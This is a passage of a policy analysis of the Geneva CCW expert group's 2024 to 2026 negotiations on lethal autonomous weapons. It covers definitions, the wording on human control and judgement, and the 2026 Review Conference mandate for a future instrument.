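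The group found it harder to agree on timing. Brazil worried about loitering munitions, drones that circle over an area until they find a target and dive into it. If an operator names a target and the munition then searches for hours or days, the scene may have changed completely before it strikes. Brazil thought the exclusion should apply only if personnel also chose the time and circumstances of the engagement. In den Bosch tried adding "and the moment of engagement", which Pakistan called the most important improvement in the draft.

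Singapore objected to the addition because nobody who launches a missile or torpedo at a moving target can specify when it will hit. Türkiye observed that the addition turned one condition into two, so a weapon whose operator chose the target but not the firing moment would again fit the description. Pakistan wanted such weapons included. The United Kingdom proposed "circumstances" instead, the United States proposed "the timing of the attack", and India suggested leaving the matter to the later paragraph on limits such as duration and area. The understandings of 4 September mention neither time nor circumstances, so they do not settle whether the description covers a munition that searches for one chosen vehicle for three days.

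The exclusion is also in some tension with the capability test, because the test looks at what a weapon can do, while the exclusion depends on how people use it in a particular attack. The same loitering munition is excluded when a crew sends it against one identified launcher but covered when the crew releases it over a valley to look for launchers. That is tolerable for rules about conducting attacks, but less helpful to an engineer or a lawyer who has to decide, years before anybody uses the weapon, whether the rules on design and testing apply.

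### Components that operate together

Weapons increasingly depend on equipment located elsewhere. Russia wanted the description to cover systems whose launcher, sensors and command post are separate units. Mexico valued the term "functionally integrated" because it showed that the parts need not form a single physical unit. The United States said the term "really doesn't work for us" and proposed "whose integrated functions enable the system to", which would have made clear that the whole system, rather than a single component, does the targeting. The United Kingdom complained that there was no agreed definition of functional integration.

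On 31 August, In den Bosch replaced the phrase with "operate together". He thought the new wording "ultimately conveys the same meaning" and that delegations would understand it the same way in different languages. Most speakers accepted the change, though the United Arab Emirates thought the old phrase was technically more precise and the new one perhaps broader.

Sari doubts that the meaning is the same. His example is a military weather station that sends data to a missile battery. The battery can fire without the data, so the station was not functionally integrated with it. People normally design a part such as a launcher for the weapon it serves, but equipment can operate together more loosely. In a network, one sensor may spot a vehicle, a second may confirm it, and a launcher may fire, with different units in each role the next time. Nobody could then list the equipment that makes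 up the autonomous weapon in advance.

Sari thinks the capability test widens the description further. Read literally, it might include a sensor simply because the sensor could contribute to an attack. If ordinary sensors count as parts of a weapon system, states may have to review them under Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty on armed conflict that requires its parties to check whether new weapons, means and methods of warfare would be lawful. Sari finds it unclear whether the group intended this.

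His doubts about loose networks seem right. The chair gave an assurance but no test for what counts as a component, and governments understood the words differently when they accepted them. Pakistan agreed on the understanding that the phrase covers systems spread across separate units. Australia had said the text from that morning was not meant to cover software that only supplies information to an autonomous weapon, and had been open to making that clearer. Both readings can fit some systems, but they conflict when the software's output goes straight to a launcher.

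The point about single sensors is weaker. In the adopted sentence, "is capable of" is singular and most naturally refers to the combination, so the test applies to a sensor only as part of a combination. The report also cannot extend any state's duties under Additional Protocol I. Türkiye, which is not a party to that treaty, said for the record that it would conduct legal reviews only in line with its own obligations. The problem would become serious if states copied the phrase into a binding instrument and attached duties to every component. India had a similar concern about civilian industry, since many of these components have more peaceful uses than military ones, and it asked for a paragraph to protect civilian research.

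### Four systems under three wordings

The table shows the effect of this drafting by applying the Pentagon's 2023 directive, China's five features from 2018 and the 2026 text to four systems. The 2026 results follow the chair's recorded understandings.

| System | United States, 2023 | China, 2018 | Geneva group, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loitering munition | Yes, if it picks its own target | No | Yes, if it picks its own target; uncertain if it hunts a chosen target for days |
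| Ship's close-in defence gun in automatic mode | Yes, but exempt from senior review | No | Probably yes |
| Target-recommending software | No | No | No by itself; uncertain when connected to a weapon |
| Anti-vehicle mine | No, because the directive leaves out mines | No | Uncertain |

China's column is the simplest, because a system must have all five features to meet its definition. The mine comes closest, but it doesn't qualify because it doesn't learn. It can kill with no person involved, its owner may be unable to stop it, and a crude one will explode under a bus as readily as under a tank.

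Defence ministries worried most about the close-in gun. *Increasing Complexity* (2023), a study by the Dutch peace organisation PAX, explains that people tend to find such systems less troubling because the user is close by and can switch the system off, and because its targets are simple objects such as shells in the sky. Those facts make lawful use easier, but they do not affect a test based on what the weapon can do. A gun that can choose and shoot down an aircraft can kill the pilot. The Czech delegate had asked the group to avoid any reading that automatically included air and missile defences, but the adopted sentence does not exempt them. A defence that could fire only at incoming missiles might still fall outside the definition, since destroying a missile arguably does not result in loss of life. States could also exempt defensive systems later under sub-paragraph C.

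Whether software falls under the paragraph depends largely on what it connects to. UNODA's *Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* describes a vision system that draws an operator's attention to objects but cannot respond to them. By itself, such a program is outside the paragraph because it cannot engage anything. Suppose an army links it to launchers and requires an officer to approve each shot, but the network has a setting that skips the approval. If the test is what the system can do, the combination arguably qualifies even while the officer approves every shot, unless the exclusion for targets that personnel chose themselves applies. Neither the adopted sentence nor the chair's understandings cover this case.

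Whether a mine counts as an autonomous weapon depends on how "identify" and "select" are read. TRENDS Research & Advisory, a think tank, counts anti-vehicle mines because a trigger sets them off without a person operating them. But a plain pressure fuse only registers weight, which is hard to describe as identifying a target. A mine whose sensors can distinguish a tank from a lorry by sound fits those words better. The United Kingdom resisted wording that would cover munitions already in use, citing mines as one example. China argued that "emerging technologies" should not include old weapons that international law already regulates, as a CCW protocol does for mines. Those arguments would exclude even the mine that can distinguish between vehicles, but the main sentence has no exception for existing weapons.

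## Meaningful human control and the phrases that replaced it

The 2026 description leaves open what people have to do when they use an autonomous weapon. Many governments and campaigners wanted to require "meaningful human control". Article 36, a British organisation named after the treaty provision on weapons reviews, brought the phrase into the debate in April 2013 in a paper on British policy. The organisation wanted people to keep meaningful control over each attack, not just over the decision to deploy a weapon.

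The word "meaningful" was meant to exclude control in name only. If a computer marks a vehicle as hostile and an officer has two seconds to approve the attack, the officer has no chance to check whether the computer is right. Article 36 did not count such approval as meaningful control. In 2016 it listed what meaningful control would need: predictable, reliable and transparent technology, accurate information for the user, time to judge and intervene, and people who are accountable for the result.

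The organisation accepted that "appropriate", "effective" or "sufficient" could replace "meaningful", since each leaves open what the control consists of. "Meaningful human control" was always a heading for requirements that governments had yet to agree on.

### Judgement before launch and control after it

The Pentagon had chosen different words five months earlier. Its 2012 directive requires weapon designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The Congressional Research Service explains that this means people take part in deciding how, when, where and why to use the weapon, not that they control it manually.

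The difference between judgement and control matters most for a weapon that keeps searching after launch. Suppose a commander studies a valley at dawn, finds only enemy launchers there and releases a munition that will search for them for six hours. At noon a column of refugees enters the valley. The commander exercised judgement at dawn, perhaps good judgement, but control depends on whether anybody can keep the attack's effects within what the commander judged acceptable, for example by recalling the munition at noon or by having limited its flight to one hour.

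A person can exercise control in this sense without watching the weapon throughout. According to a United Nations transcript, the ICRC told the Geneva group in the last week of the 2026 talks that IHL requires people to control a weapon's effects in the circumstances of a specific attack, but does not necessarily require direct human control over the weapon system.

The United States had a serious argument for preferring "judgement". In a 2018 working paper, it pointed out that an operator who approves every recommended strike by reflex may control the weapon but exercises hardly any judgement. "Judgement" is therefore a stricter standard than "control" when an officer has only seconds to approve a strike, but a weaker one when the munition is already in flight.

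### From "human element" to "context-appropriate"

The Geneva group looked for words that both camps could accept. Digital Watch's *GGE on LAWS adopts 2018 report* describes the group's 2018 report as discussing "the human element" in lethal force and "human-machine interaction". Under one of the 2019 guiding principles, human-machine interaction, which may take various forms and occur at various stages of a weapon's life, should ensure compliance with the law. The principle sets no minimum level of human involvement, because merely switching a weapon on counts as interaction.

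Other drafting was closer to the American position. Digital Watch's *Chair summary highlights GGE on LAWS’ work* lists a possible basis for consensus in which an operator or commander would exercise judgement over the operational context, partly through constraints on the weapon. In 2022, British defence policy combined wording from both positions when it opposed AI weapons without "meaningful and context-appropriate human involvement".

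The wording in the rolling text became "context-appropriate human judgement and control", which includes each side's preferred noun but drops "meaningful". Belgium later reminded the group that Belgium and many others had started from "meaningful human control", and Norway called the newer phrase "a major concession".

"Context-appropriate" allows the human role to vary. A gun defending a ship on the open sea arguably needs less supervision than a drone over a town, and few governments dispute that. But the phrase sets no minimum, and the armed force using the weapon usually assesses the context. The Geneva Centre for Security Policy (GCSP, 2024) urged states to specify what control required, because otherwise they might resort to "nominal human control". It cited research on automation bias, people's tendency to defer to machines.

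The chair tried to clarify the phrase in 2025 with a background paper and a set of questions, including whether control had to be direct. Human Rights Watch (2025), which has consistently called for meaningful human control, welcomed the discussion of what it called a "related concept". Delegates were still debating what the phrase meant that September, according to Reaching Critical Will's *Group of Governmental Experts on autonomous weapons digs into details* (2025).

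Meanwhile, the duty attached to the phrase became weaker. Digital Watch reports that the November 2024 version prohibited systems operating without context-appropriate human control and judgement. In a binding treaty, that would have made the absence of control a violation in itself, even if the attack hit only soldiers. By December 2025, the GGE on LAWS draft stated only that such judgement and control "is needed" to ensure that the weapons' use and effects comply with international law, which made human control a means of obeying other rules.

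### The measures in the December 2025 draft

The December draft gave the phrase content through five measures that states should take:

- operate the weapons under a responsible chain of command and control, with a human assessing the legal obligations and due regard for ethical considerations;
- ensure that the people responsible can adequately anticipate and control the effects, including by limiting the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of engagements;
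- prevent the system from significantly changing its mission parameters without human intervention, including through machine learning during use;
- ensure that people can deactivate the weapon in time, "and/or" build in a way for it to destroy, deactivate or neutralise itself;
- confine the weapon to a defined perimeter and use it only against military objects.

Under these measures, the commander in the valley would have had to limit the time, area and number of strikes before launch. The munition could not have switched on its own at noon from targeting launchers to targeting trucks. But because of "and/or", a munition that destroys itself after six hours would have satisfied the fourth measure even if nobody could recall it when the refugees arrived. The draft also set no maximum duration or area.

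The draft report of July 2026 changed the last measure. The ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) objected that the draft no longer restricted the weapons to attacking objects that are military by nature. That restriction would have protected a bus carrying soldiers, because a bus becomes a lawful target only through its use. By the time the weapon strikes, the bus may be carrying schoolchildren again. The ICRC wanted the restriction restored, but it still thought the July text was a sufficient basis for treaty negotiations because it kept the other measures.

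### "Good faith human judgement and care"

In March 2026 the United States rejected the term "human control" and proposed "good faith human judgement and care" instead (Varella, 2026, *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 2*). Varella, who campaigns for a treaty, links this to the Pentagon's dispute with the AI company Anthropic, which had barred the use of its model in fully autonomous weapons. The dispute was probably not the main cause, since the United States had preferred "judgement" for more than a decade.

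The American wording, which calls for good faith and care, has some basis in law. Under international humanitarian law, commanders must take care to spare civilians, but they are judged on the information reasonably available to them at the time, not on what they learn afterwards. An officer who honestly and carefully misreads a scene has therefore not necessarily broken the law.

However, both terms describe how a person behaves, not what that person can do. In the final session, Pakistan's delegate said that "Care is a standard of conduct", while capacity is an ability to act, according to the United Nations transcript. A commander who studied every image of the target area before an attack took care, even if nobody could stop the munition later.

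Varella writes that many delegations rejected the American phrase as insufficient to protect civilians or uphold the law. Opponents of "human control" argued that IHL does not contain the term. Pakistan replied that states should ask whether the safeguards could meet the challenges of this century, not whether the words had appeared before. Denmark later answered on more legal grounds that IHL has no explicit rule requiring human judgement and control, but that a force cannot comply with the rules on attacks without some human involvement.

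### Moving the word "human"

At the final session the chair, Robert in den Bosch, suggested changing "human judgement and control" to "control and human judgement". In the original phrase "human" naturally applies to both nouns, but in the new order it applies only to "judgement".

Israel supported the reversal. It had objected that readers would take the earlier order to require ongoing human control while the weapon operated. In its view, people could exercise judgement through the system's design, the settings they chose and the decision to activate it. The United Kingdom argued that human mechanisms are only some of the controls that lawful use may require.

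Pakistan thought that "control" alone could be read to mean that "a machine could control itself". It pointed out that people limit the area, set the target profile and keep the ability to deactivate the weapon. Sri Lanka wanted "judgement" to come before "control" so that control would serve a person's legal and moral reasoning instead of becoming a technical matter. Human Rights Watch's *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), a statement to the session, asked the group to link "human" to both "judgement" and "control".

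In den Bosch tried to meet this concern with a second sentence. Under it, humans exercise control "directly or indirectly", provided they determine from the attack's anticipated effects that the use will comply with IHL. Greece and Bulgaria could accept the reversed order partly because this sentence made clear who exercised control. Nigeria and Bangladesh worried that indirect control might become nominal. Sri Lanka called "indirect" a legal loophole that could reduce human control to programming before the mission.

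Norway and Pakistan found the condition more troubling than the adverbs because, as they read it, a determination before launch might satisfy the whole requirement. Ireland proposed that people should also retain the capacity to give effect to their judgement "throughout the operation of the system".

Singapore objected that air defence leaves a person too little time to intervene meaningfully. It thought the Irish wording implied constant control, which would contradict the idea of autonomy. Finland added that every weapon has a point of no return. Norway answered that the wording did not require constant direct control, but that if the law demanded a judgement at some moment, people had to be able to apply it to the weapon at that moment.

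Norway proposed a version that referred to reassessment when circumstances change. This wording answers much of the air-defence objection, because the circumstances around an incoming missile seldom change in three seconds. Reassessment would still matter for a munition that flies for six hours. Finland's point about irreversible attacks would remain, but a commander can allow for it by keeping the period short.

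### Duties or examples

The governments also disagreed about whether a state had to take every measure on the list. Australia could not support wording that required them all in every circumstance, and Canada did not regard the measures as cumulative obligations. Israel wanted the list to be introduced with the words "can include, where appropriate". Bangladesh feared that permissive wording would make essential safeguards optional.

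The ICRC thought all the measures were necessary but accepted that their details could vary. It noted that the draft set no maximum area or time and that some measures only required people to be *able* to limit or deactivate a weapon. Norway liked the chair's introduction to the list because it made the measures neither mandatory nor optional. Pakistan preferred mandatory wording but was willing to leave the question open, as long as the text did not call them optional.

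The detailed proposals from the United States and China show that a government's preferred phrase reveals little about the restrictions it will accept. The table compares their proposals at the final session with the December draft.

| Measure | December 2025 draft | United States, final session | China, final session |
|---|---|---|---|
| Command and assessment | Responsible chain of command, with a human assessing legal obligations and due regard for ethics | Chain of human command that applies the IHL rules, and an assessment of expected civilian harm | Less detail on the legal assessment |
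| Limits on the operation | Types of target, duration, area and number of engagements | Measures to limit civilian harm, including by restricting scale, duration and area, or adjusting targets, timing and location | Keep types of target, but not scale, duration or area |
| Changes to the mission | No significant change by the system without human intervention | Objected on practical and legal grounds | Objected because the measure might imply constant human control |
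| Stopping the weapon | Timely deactivation and/or self-destruction, self-deactivation or self-neutralisation | Neutralise it when it no longer serves its military purpose, if feasible; redirect, suspend or cancel attacks, if feasible | Build in deactivation and self-destruction during development, as needed |

China supported returning to the original order and said that human control should be a core element of the paragraph, but it wanted to remove the limits on duration and area, which would have most restricted the munition over the valley. The United States opposed "human control" but held that IHL always requires a responsible chain of command, an assessment of anticipated effects, and measures to limit civilian harm. It even found the chair's "can limit" too weak, because the law requires people to limit the effects as necessary, not merely to be able to.

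The American list was flexible in other ways. How thorough an assessment had to be would have depended on what counted as feasible, and some measures for stopping a weapon would have applied only when feasible. Still, the American wording on limiting a weapon's effects was arguably stricter than China's, even though China preferred the stronger phrase.

### The adopted wording

The September 2026 report keeps the reversed order. The week after its adoption, according to a United Nations transcript, in den Bosch told the parties that the report requires control and human judgement to ensure compliance with the international law applicable in armed conflict. Italy noted that people may exercise these directly or indirectly. The report also includes measures to put them into practice. The United States praised the paragraphs on the subject as "critical advances in our collective thinking".

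Other governments were less satisfied. Austria said that a few delegations had proposed fundamental changes at the last minute and that the group had deleted important paragraphs. Panama regretted the loss of practical guidance on applying human judgement and control. Human Rights Watch listed what the text had lost and named Russia and the United States among the states that insisted on weakening it.

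The first item on the list is design and development. The December draft required states to take the prohibitions, requirements and measures into account when designing and developing the weapons, as well as when using them. Losing the reference to design and development matters because people using a weapon can exercise only the forms of control its designers have provided; an officer cannot, for example, recall a munition that has no receiver. The Pentagon's directive applies its duty to design for much the same reason. The report does not ignore the earlier stages altogether, since in den Bosch said it includes measures to reduce risks at various stages of a weapon's life.

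References to ethical considerations, which some governments had resisted, disappeared too, as Panama confirmed. The United Arab Emirates was flexible about mentioning ethics but did not want the mention to create additional legal obligations. Israel found it confusing to combine legal and ethical assessments with the chain of command. The practical loss is probably small, because "due regard" requires little of a commander who has already found an attack lawful. But the deletion removed an acknowledgement that a lawful attack could still raise an ethical objection, for instance to a machine choosing which soldier to kill.

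Human Rights Watch also wrote that the report narrows the applicable law from all international law to IHL alone. This seems slightly overstated, at least for the paragraph on the human role. In den Bosch described the law as "international law applicable in armed conflict", which is broader than IHL. The United States had proposed similar wording, which follows the CCW's preamble, and several governments that wanted a broad reference could accept it. Norway understood it to include human rights law as far as it applies in armed conflict, and Australia thought it covered the law of state responsibility. But the wording gives less support to arguments about police use of such weapons in peacetime.

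### Predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability

The four technical terms on Human Rights Watch's list were not in the December draft. Acheson (2026), in *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 1*, records a complaint in January that predictability, traceability and reliability were missing. By July the ICRC could cite a paragraph that required all four. Their removal is therefore a loss compared with the summer text but not with the December draft.

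A system is predictable if its users can foresee what it will do, and reliable if it consistently works as intended. It is explainable if people can understand why it produced a result, and traceable if investigators can reconstruct how it did so. Stop Killer Robots' *Box IV* (2026) linked predictability and reliability to users' ability to understand a weapon's effects, which the campaign regards as part of meaningful human control. Article 36 had drawn a similar link ten years earlier.

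Some opponents of the paragraph did not oppose the idea behind it. According to the United Nations transcript, In den Bosch acknowledged on 3 September that some delegations did not regard the terms as agreed language under IHL or share an interpretation of them. He kept the terms that day and added clarifications. In another United Nations transcript from the talks, a delegate raised the more practical concern that the terms have separate technical meanings, but thought a system should be predictable and explainable enough to inform human judgement and ensure lawful use.

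The report keeps some of the substance. As In den Bosch told the parties, it requires that people can understand the weapons' use and anticipated effects in different circumstances, which is hard to achieve with a weapon nobody can predict. The requirement does much less to replace traceability, because a commander may understand a weapon well enough to use it lawfully even if an investigator cannot establish why it struck a particular house.

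Human Rights Watch's list also leaves out a change that bears more directly on control. In the last hours before adoption, the group seems to have dropped a limit on a system's ability to change its mission parameters. On the afternoon of 4 September, according to the United Nations transcript, Türkiye was still discussing a paragraph on mission parameters, which it understood to allow autonomous functions, including for navigation and self-protection, within parameters that a person had already authorised. A week later, France named limits on a system's ability to change its mission parameters among the elements missing from the report. The limit would have prevented a weapon from giving itself a new task after the commander had judged the old one.

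### How Türkiye and Russia read the result

Before the report was adopted, Türkiye stated for the record that references to control and human judgement "do not establish new legal standards beyond existing IHL". It also said it did not read them as requiring constant direct human control over a weapon at every phase of its use.

The point about constant control was not very controversial. Norway, Pakistan and Ireland had supported wording that disclaimed it, and China wanted to keep such a disclaimer. Fewer states supported the point about legal standards. Australia likewise regarded control and human judgement as a means of complying with IHL, not as a separate obligation. But Belgium had wanted mandatory measures so that the paragraphs would do more than restate the law.

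After the adoption, Russia told the parties that it wants each state to decide the "specific forms and methods" of human control for itself. If other governments accept this, they will struggle to show that Russia has chosen too little control without also showing that it has broken IHL. Austria warned at the same meeting that a "myriad of national approaches" could undermine the law.

### Did vague wording win consent or empty the duty?

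The case for the compromise is that it brought in governments that would have blocked something stricter. Israel had opposed the earlier phrase, the United States had refused "human control", and Russia opposed new restrictions, but all three let the report through. Ukraine, which wanted criteria for human decisions in the text, accepted that not fully defining control and judgement could be a deliberate strategy. It warned that states should do this "with our eyes open", because certain actors could exploit the gap.

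The reluctant governments agreed only after the group had changed the word order, accepted indirect control and removed specific provisions. Vague wording alone had not been enough. "Context-appropriate human judgement and control" already let each state set its own level, but the United States still refused "human control" in March. The reluctant governments might have accepted more of the removed provisions if others had held out longer, but under a consensus rule, holding out on the last night of the mandate risked ending with no agreement.

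The critics' case is easier to test on the example of the munition over the valley. Another government could have used the December measures to ask how long the munition was allowed to fly, how many targets it could attack and whether it could change its own mission. Under the adopted text, the state that launched it can answer that a commander assessed the likely effects at dawn and controlled it indirectly through its settings. A critic would then have to argue that the assessment was unreasonable or the precautions inadequate, which existing law already allows.

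The duty has some force. A government that released such a weapon without anyone assessing its likely effects would contradict a text it helped adopt, and critics could use that against it. But the duty sets a low minimum, which the United States had already described as necessary under IHL.

This weakness comes more from the loss of the measures than from the loss of the word "meaningful". That word was also vague, and it would have added little to China's version of the measures, which had no limits on duration or area. The ICRC was still calling for "meaningful human control" in November 2026, but the additions it had requested from the Geneva group were specific prohibitions and limits.

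## Words that fix legal force in the Geneva talks

The duty to assess an attack's likely effects would have more legal force in a treaty than it has in the Geneva group's 2026 report. If the CCW parties copied the wording into a protocol, a state that ratified it and then released a munition without any assessment would break a treaty obligation. Much of the argument in Geneva since 2023 has therefore been about words that affect whether a text can be legally binding, rather than words that describe weapons.

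### Elements of an instrument

In November 2023 the CCW parties gave the expert group three years to formulate elements of an instrument "without prejudging its nature". In den Bosch called the mandate "a carefully crafted formula". Diplomats use "instrument" for treaties, political declarations and codes of conduct alike. The mandate also required only elements, so a government could agree to all of them and still refuse to adopt an instrument.

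The rest of the mandate required the group to consider "the example of existing Protocols within the Convention", which are binding, and "other options", which need not be. Supporters of a treaty could treat the three years as preparation for a sixth protocol. Opponents could answer that nobody had authorised one, and in den Bosch agreed on that point, telling UN delegates in 2025 that a legally binding instrument went beyond the group's mandate.

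Some governments were more flexible about the content because the text would not be a treaty. According to a United Nations (2026) transcript, Portugal reminded the group on 3 September 2026 that "we are not negotiating a treaty" and concluded that delegations had more room to compromise. France said much the same and was willing to accept the chair's text.

Delegations still cared how official the elements looked. Another United Nations (2026) transcript records that in March 2026 Russia called the group's material "understandings and ideas" and did not want subsections in the report's conclusions. That label and layout would have made the elements look more like notes of a discussion than a draft. Pakistan wanted to preserve the elements, preferably in an annex. Its delegate recalled the last night of the 2023 session, when tired delegates "ended up deleting almost everything from the report".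 The chair's September draft gave the elements their own subsection.

Treaty supporters had begun to treat the elements in the rolling text as a first draft. In September 2025, Brazil, speaking for 42 countries, called the text a "sufficient basis for negotiations" (quoted in Automated Decision Research, *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE*, 2026). A year later, more than 70 states had said they were ready to negotiate from it. Stop Killer Robots (2026) counted 66 CCW parties among them.

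### "Shall", "must" and "should"

Treaty drafters use "shall" for obligations and "should" for recommendations. The use of "must" is less settled. In a text that is not a treaty, drafters often use it to restate a duty that already exists in other law. For example, the group's 2023 report said that states must not use weapons incapable of complying with IHL.

A verb alone does not make a text binding. States have treaty obligations only if they consent to them, so "shall" in an expert report creates no new duty. But judges look at wording to decide what governments intended. In 1994 the International Court of Justice held that minutes signed by the foreign ministers of Qatar and Bahrain were a binding agreement, although Bahrain's minister said he had never intended to make one. An expert report is much further from a treaty than those minutes were. For a government that opposes a treaty,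 the more practical worry is that "shall" would become agreed language that others could copy into one.

On 3 September, after many versions, in den Bosch removed the 2026 report's paragraph on manufacturing, stockpiling and transferring autonomous weapons. According to the United Nations transcript, he explained that some delegations could not accept "shall" because "it implies treaty language", while "should" risked "watering down existing obligations". He added that the subject might return in future negotiations.

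The rules on arms transfers show why "should" worried people. Parties to the Arms Trade Treaty may not authorise a transfer if they know the buyer would use the weapons for certain war crimes. If a later text said only that states "should not" make such transfers, an exporter could argue that governments now regarded the rule as advice. There is a precedent for "shall" in the CCW's own protocol on blinding lasers, under which parties "shall not transfer" those weapons. But that protocol is a treaty, and the reluctant governments did not want the report to resemble one.

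The argument against "should" is weaker for manufacturing and stockpiling. IHL mainly regulates how armed forces use weapons, and little existing law stops a state from making or storing a weapon it could use lawfully, so a recommendation would have had few duties to weaken. For transfers, a short clause preserving existing obligations might have solved the problem. The dispute was therefore probably about more than the choice of verb, and some governments may not have wanted the group to discuss what they build and sell. Austria, Brazil and Belgium regretted the deletion but did not delay the text over it. Armenia had wanted the report to address transfers and the risk that weapons would be diverted to other users.

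The word "must" stayed in the report. Before the group adopted the report, Türkiye stated for the record that it understood "must" as restating the obligations each state already has. On this reading, the same sentence can require different things of different governments. For example, a sentence about reviewing new weapons would require less of Türkiye than of the parties to Additional Protocol I.

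The United States had raised a similar point the day before the adoption. It wanted the report to state legal principles accurately and to make clear when a sentence was not stating law, and it noted that the delegations were parties to different treaties. In den Bosch had already reworded several paragraphs to allow for varying national obligations. This made the report easier to accept, but a reader has to know which treaties a state has joined to work out what "must" requires of it.

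### Three proposals for the next mandate

The CCW parties met for their Seventh Review Conference on 16 November 2026, with the Swiss ambassador Julien Thöni presiding. They had to decide what the expert group would do next, but a dispute over observers' rights disrupted the opening day (Arete News, *Russia stalls talks as countries push for autonomous weapons treaty*, 2026). Løvold's *Russian bid to sideline the EU threatens to derail AI weapons treaty* (2026) had reported that diplomats expected Russia to object to the practice of letting observers such as the European Union speak.

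The parties never adopted an agenda or rules of procedure, according to 日本時事新聞's *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (2026), a Japanese news report based on the conference's final document. They also did not formally review the convention, which is the purpose of such conferences. The final document does not name the states that objected. The table uses details from the Japanese report to compare the main proposals for the group's mandate with the one the parties adopted.

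| Proposal | What the group would produce | Deadline | Meeting time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama | A new protocol | Draft for the parties' 2027 meeting | 25 days in 2027 |
| Proposal in a conference document | A new protocol | Draft for the parties' 2028 meeting | 15 days a year |
| United States | A non-binding instrument | First version by the end of 2029 | 10 days a year |
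| Adopted mandate | An instrument of undecided legal nature | Report to the parties' 2028 meeting | 10 days a year |

The seven states argued that negotiators should settle the remaining issues while drafting, instead of holding another round of discussions first. Most governments backed the two-year route to a protocol, which would have given negotiators more time.

The United States argued that governments could revise a non-binding text more easily as technology and military practice changed, and could apply it without ratification. It also said that nobody had shown a need for new legal limits, and that autonomous functions could reduce the danger to civilians. The mandate it proposed would have run for five years, until the next review conference in 2031.

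The point about speed is fair. A CCW protocol takes effect six months after 20 states have accepted it, and the blinding lasers protocol, adopted in October 1995, entered into force only in July 1998. But governments can follow a protocol's rules voluntarily while they wait, and they can drop a non-binding text as easily as they can revise it. The American timetable also weakens the argument, because a first version in 2029 would have come a year after the protocol that most governments wanted to draft.

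### From "protocol" to "instrument"

The proposal for a protocol lost its legal force over about a day and a half. Løvold reports that by Thursday evening delegates had bracketed all its operative parts. They had added "consider and formulate" as an alternative to "negotiate", and "instrument or instruments" as an alternative to "protocol". They had also qualified the text's purpose, so that it would mainly "clarify" or "codify" existing law and add new rules only "where necessary".

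On Friday afternoon, the proposal on the screen was for a "framework protocol". According to Løvold, nobody seemed to know what that was, since the CCW is already a framework treaty. Overnight, this became a "protocol", and then an instrument with binding and non-binding provisions and "the presumption of a protocol". Delegates soon dropped the presumption. It would have put some political pressure on a government that wanted a weaker form, but it would have had little legal effect, because under a consensus rule one objection could still have defeated it.

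At about two in the morning the text read "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". This wording no longer committed the parties to a treaty, which already met the main American demand. According to Løvold, Russia still objected to "negotiate" and to "prohibitions and restrictions". By half past three the parties had dropped both phrases and agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument".

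The change of verb probably mattered less than the effort spent on it suggests. Other UN bodies have used "elaborate" to launch binding treaties. Russia itself sponsored the 2019 General Assembly resolution that set up a committee to "elaborate a comprehensive international convention" on cybercrime, which the Assembly adopted five years later. The word "convention" made the committee's goal a treaty. In Geneva, supporters of a treaty had given up the equivalent noun, "protocol", before the verb changed.

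Losing "prohibitions and restrictions" was more serious. The words come almost unchanged from the CCW's full title, the Convention on Prohibitions or Restrictions on the Use of Certain Conventional Weapons, and would have required the group to include at least some of each. According to 日本時事新聞, the ICRC had pointed out in a working paper that the group failed to agree on specific prohibitions and limits in September and only reaffirmed general principles of IHL. The new mandate does not rule out a ban on weapons such as those whose behaviour users cannot predict, but a government that opposes a ban can now say that the parties considered asking for prohibitions and decided against it.

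Russia and the United States could have let the others negotiate a protocol and then declined to join, since a CCW protocol binds only the states that accept it. By May 2026, 111 states had accepted the protocol on blinding lasers. But other governments could still have used a finished protocol as a standard for judging the two countries' conduct, and it might have bound allies who fight alongside them. Some governments that are less hostile to regulation also want the major powers included. Japan said in 2024 that it wanted "effective rules" rather than legally binding provisions. 日本時事新聞 argues that a protocol without Japan's neighbours would restrict Japan and leave their weapons unregulated.

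### The mandate for 2027 and 2028

The parties endorsed the elements from the group's September report and asked the group to turn them into an instrument, again without prejudging its nature. The instrument is meant to specify which principles and requirements of IHL apply to LAWS and how states should implement them. The group will also consider whether states need to codify IHL or develop it further. Its report to the parties' 2028 meeting must recommend what legal nature and form the instrument should take, including whether the parties should adopt it as a binding protocol. The group must agree on both the instrument and the report by consensus. Its first session runs from 1 to 5 March 2027.

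Thöni and the Swiss foreign ministry called the outcome a "significant step forward" after more than ten years of talks, according to Jurist, and said the consensus rule had made an immediate treaty mandate impossible. The ICRC regretted that the parties "failed to agree to a clear and immediate negotiation mandate", but thought the broad support for negotiations sent a strong signal. Nicole van Rooijen, who directs Stop Killer Robots, said the delay put civilians at risk. Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of AI, called the outcome an "empty agreement". Løvold concluded that states serious about protecting people from these weapons would have to seek rules outside the CCW.

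Halfway through the conference, Stop Killer Robots published *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*, but Jurist describes the 98 as states "supporting or open to" negotiating one. A government that is open to a treaty may still reject the one it is offered. The earlier total of more than 70 states counted something different, namely states that had said they were ready to negotiate on the basis of the group's text, so support did not necessarily grow by a third between September and November. Still, far more governments wanted or would accept negotiations than openly opposed them.

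### What the open wording gained and postponed

Thöni's assessment has some basis. From 2024 to 2026 the group could write only elements of an instrument, and its chair considered a binding instrument beyond its mandate. The group now has to draft the instrument and say whether it should be a protocol. Treaty supporters also got their 2028 deadline, three years before the end of the American mandate, and kept every major military power in the talks.

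In return, treaty supporters postponed the decision that mattered most to them and gave every opponent another chance to block it. If one government objects in 2028, the group cannot recommend a protocol. Supporters can also block a weak non-binding text, which gives them some leverage over the United States, since it has proposed such a text. They have much less leverage over Russia, which would lose little if the group produced nothing.

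Leaving the legal form open will also make the drafting harder. Delegates will have to choose between "shall" and "should" without knowing whether they are writing a treaty, and the paragraph on manufacture, stockpiling and transfer could fail again for the same reason. Limits that a government would accept in a voluntary code may end up in a protocol, so cautious governments will probably bargain over each sentence as if it could bind them. Portugal was able to urge flexibility in September 2026 because no treaty was under negotiation, but that argument will be less persuasive in March 2027, when the group starts work on a text it may recommend as a protocol.

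## How the General Assembly separated military from civilian AI

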